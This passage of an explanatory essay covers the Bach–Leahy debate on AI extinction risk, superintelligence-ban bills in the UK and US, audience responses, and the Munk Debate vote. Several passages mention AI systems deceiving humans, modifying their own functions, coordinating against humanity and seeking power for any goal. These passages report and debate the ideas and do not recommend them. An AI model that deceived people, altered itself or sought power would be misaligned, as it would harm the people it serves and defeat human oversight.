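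He has since campaigned with ControlAI, a group that wants to ban superintelligence. The group says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it drafted British legislation with a parliamentary lawyer's help, as a first step towards an international agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The government refused but was open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Bills like this rarely become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes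 that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

Two weeks later, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill. It would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Violators could spend up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

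Twenty years in prison is a serious penalty only for people whom American police can arrest. The bill would have the new department and the State Department pursue international agreements, and Casar acknowledged that some people oppose a mandatory pause at home without one. Donald Trump had told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which describes the version of the race in which no amount of patience protects a deal.

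Bach's point about going backwards also applies to the bill, which would ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. Leahy might call that a reason to hurry, but the law would have to take away products that people use every day, which is harder than forbidding something nobody has built.

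Leahy has made real progress toward the common knowledge he wanted, since legislators in two countries now discuss a ban that would have sounded eccentric in June 2023. But the bills are not evidence that anyone could enforce a ban, especially between rival states.

Bach's reasons were much the same in 2025 as in 2023, though he compared the risks more bluntly. In 2023 he told Trazzi that AI research was still too slow, and that another slump in the field might end humanity's last chance to build AI, because technological civilization might not last many more decades. Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* (2025) reports him saying that humanity faces a bigger existential threat from delaying AI than from building it too fast. It also reports that he thought climate change, supervolcanoes and our own "inability to stay aligned with survival"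 were more likely to kill us than a runaway algorithm.

Bach is equally relaxed in The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism*, where he answers "no" when the host asks whether we should be afraid of AI. One of his reasons, according to the episode notes, is that a $20-a-month subscription gives anyone in the world access to a thousand Einsteins. Leahy fears a similar-sounding prospect, a thousand von Neumanns.

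## How listeners responded

Few written responses to the debate survive. A copy of its YouTube page shows eleven viewer comments, besides the list of quotations, although the heading above them gives the total as 21. No thread about the episode is easy to find on Reddit, Hacker News or any other forum. The most substantial response came from Trazzi, who got Bach to argue for three more hours.

### Comments under the video

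Two of the eleven viewers who commented on Machine Learning Street Talk's video praised Bach. One liked his claim that corporations and institutions resemble living organisms, and that AI is a natural and possibly inevitable outgrowth of them. (None of the surviving quotations contains this claim.) The other wrote that Bach spoke with such respect and empathy that it was easy to hear his point of view, whereas people stop listening to speakers who are selfish or disrespectful. The comment doesn't name Leahy, but he was the only other guest.

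A third viewer did name Leahy, calling him "annoying and standoffish". The complaint was partly about how he argued. The viewer thought Leahy brushed topics aside because he assumed he knew how the conversation would go, when he should have taken the time to explain exactly what he believed. The viewer may have a point. In the surviving quotations, for instance, Leahy says that several AGIs would coordinate against humanity because they would be coherent, but he doesn't explain why their different goals wouldn't set them against each other. He may have explained this elsewhere in the recording.

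The other comments are milder. One viewer agreed and disagreed with both men at different points, and liked both styles. Another noticed that they seemed to agree on quite a lot, and another would have preferred MLST to call these events discussions rather than debates. The remaining five don't fit any of these groups:

- One praised both guests and asked for more.
- One thanked the host, and had needed two hours to get through the first fifteen minutes.
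- One enjoyed watching the speakers' faces.
- One wanted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber on the show.
- One asked Bach about attractors.

Two of the eleven commenters disliked Leahy's manner, if the remark about disrespect was meant for him. Even in a random sample, that result would be consistent with anything from about 2 to 52 per cent of all viewers feeling the same way. This sample isn't random, because the commenters chose to write and YouTube normally puts popular comments first, so these are probably comments that other viewers liked. Still, the contrast in manner was noticeable enough for people to bring it up unprompted. Nobody mentions what they believed before watching or reports a change of mind, so we can't judge from the comments who was more persuasive.

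### Trazzi's continuation

In his introduction to The Inside View's interview with Bach, Trazzi says that the debate was "quite short" and that he wanted to continue it in more depth. He told Bach on air that the interview would not be a debate, and that he wanted to know what Bach believed about AI, what guided his view of the world, and whether any events had changed his mind. Trazzi admits that the conversation has a lot of tangents. It opens with Bach arguing that *Barbie* is a better film than *Oppenheimer*.

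He had good reason to want more time with Bach. About a year earlier, he had made a joke chart that sorted AI thinkers by whether they expected AGI to turn out well and how soon they expected it. After hearing Bach for perhaps an hour on Lex Fridman's podcast, he put him near Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for predicting that AI will kill everyone. Bach told him that he belonged between the physicist Michael Nielsen and Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, and that he thought a positive outcome was likely. If someone who interviews people about AI risk could misjudge Bach's position after an hour, MLST's viewers could easily have done the same, since Bach shared the ninety minutes with Leahy.

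The interview is a lopsided continuation of the debate. Leahy had been on Trazzi's podcast before, but he wasn't there this time, and only two of the 26 headings in the outline mention him. Trazzi raised some of Leahy's objections, along with questions from Twitter and Reddit, but he couldn't say how Leahy would have answered Bach's replies, so Bach had the last word. The interview is still the only surviving response in which anyone tests Bach's reasoning at any length.

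### Leahy and Beff Jezos

Listeners discussed Leahy's manner again after Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*, his debate with Beff Jezos. Jezos is the online persona of the founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. This debate was much longer than the one with Bach, with the concluding chapter starting after two hours and 41 minutes, and the moderator hardly intervened.

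One reader on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk, disliked what they saw as Leahy's culture-war persona and doubted it would help the cause. Another argued that only calm, polished people should speak publicly for AI safety, citing *Don't Look Up*, a satirical film in which a scientist loses her temper on television about an approaching comet and the public divides into camps. Someone correctly replied that a film isn't evidence, though the advice might still be good.

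These critics mostly agreed with Leahy about the danger. They were afraid that he would put other people off. The viewer who called him standoffish under the Bach video gave no opinion on extinction in that comment, so may also have agreed with him about it.

A LessWrong reviewer who worked through the Jezos debate with timestamps found Leahy's position consistent and straightforward, if extreme. The reviewer complained mainly that Jezos kept switching between modest claims and much stronger ones. The reviewer also thought Leahy made one tactical mistake. While explaining how societies limit competition, Leahy talked about the state's use of force in a way that Jezos later treated as a call for violence. The reviewer considered this accusation nonsense but thought Leahy could have made the same point without inviting it.

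Some organisers have tried other debate formats. In Boeree's *Anti-Debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball first debated whether government should regulate advanced AI. They then had to make the best case for each other's views, attack their own arguments and look for a solution together. This format might have helped Bach and Leahy, because Leahy could have corrected Bach's summary of his position immediately, whereas in their debate it was Trazzi who objected to the summary later.

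### The Munk Debate vote

Three days after MLST posted its video, an audience in Toronto voted on a similar question. The resolution, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

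Before the Munk debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the resolution and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent said they were willing to change their minds. An early report of the second vote put support at 61 per cent, but the organiser's official result is a swing of three points, which implies 64 per cent. LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the resolution, won because Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains support, although nearly two thirds of voters still disagreed with them.

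Munk Debates (2023) also publicised an article in The Hub with the claim that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions. This doesn't follow from the votes, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. The table uses hypothetical numbers of people switching to show four ways an audience of 100 could have produced the same result.

| Switched from yes to no | Switched from no to yes | Total who changed their minds | Final yes vote |
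|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 64 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 64 |
| 20 | 17 | 37 | 64 |
| 36 | 33 | 69 | 64 |

In the second row, each team persuades the same share of the people who started out against it, about 9 per cent. The resolution still loses three points because it began with twice as many supporters as opponents. Any side that starts with a large majority has this disadvantage under Munk's rules.

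The voting system failed in the hall during the second vote, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* points out that some of them may never have done so, and that the change may be within the margin of error. If nobody had changed their mind, but half of the opponents and 44 per cent of the supporters had answered the email, support would still have appeared to fall from 67 to 64 per cent.

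Despite these problems, the Munk vote has two advantages over YouTube comments. It gives a starting point for comparison, and it includes people who would never write a comment. But people can vote the same way for different reasons. LeCun thought people would keep AI under control, and Mitchell thought the danger was science fiction for the foreseeable future. Somebody who voted no could have agreed with either. The same resolution would have been nearly useless for judging Bach and Leahy, because both could have voted yes. Bach told Trazzi that AGI destroying humanity was possible but not very likely.

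Asking the same people for a probability before and after would be better. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that did this at Harvard in March 2026, at a talk and two-sided conversation about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The 89 people whose answers were matched estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if nobody impeded its development, which is close to what Leahy means by the default outcome. They also said how confident they were in their estimates. The median estimate afterwards was very high, at 70 per cent, but people who attend an event about a book with that title are presumably more worried than most.

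### Reasons for and against the forecasts

None of the eleven YouTube comments gives a reason to expect extinction or to rule it out. One commenter quotes a warning, close to Leahy's view, that nobody can trust AI to share our values by default, but doesn't argue for it. The viewer who liked Bach's idea about institutions might think of AI as part of nature, but that doesn't make AI safe, since cancer is part of nature too, as Bach himself would point out.

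The LessWrong thread about the Munk Debate contains much more argument. One reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points but came away closer to Bengio's view, because their points were ones the reader already knew and accepted. Bengio joined the thread to correct its author, who had reported that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. The figure was for superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom knew little or nothing about AI safety.

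Several readers discussed the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a system can be very intelligent whatever its goals are. If this is true, intelligence alone won't make an AI kind. But one reader objected that the thesis shows only that a dangerous AI is possible. Even if most possible minds are hostile to us, engineers don't choose one at random. This is a good objection to Leahy's remark about an AGI with more or less random values winning.

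The thread's author replied with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that when people leave something they care about out of a machine's instructions, the machine will often push that thing to an extreme, much as Leahy's coffee robot ignores the cat. So Leahy's argument depends on engineers leaving out something vital and failing to fix it in time, not on the values being random. The orthogonality thesis can't be used to estimate how likely that failure is.

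The same sceptical reader also doubted that the usefulness of power makes an AI likely to seek it, and quoted an analogy with choosing a number between one and a billion. People are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to choose it. Likewise, an AI might be somewhat more likely to wipe out humanity than to take up gardening, but still unlikely to do either. The analogy works if power is only slightly more attractive than the alternatives. Leahy, however, thinks that energy, resources and knowledge help with almost any goal. If he is right, even an AI whose goal was gardening could pursue them.
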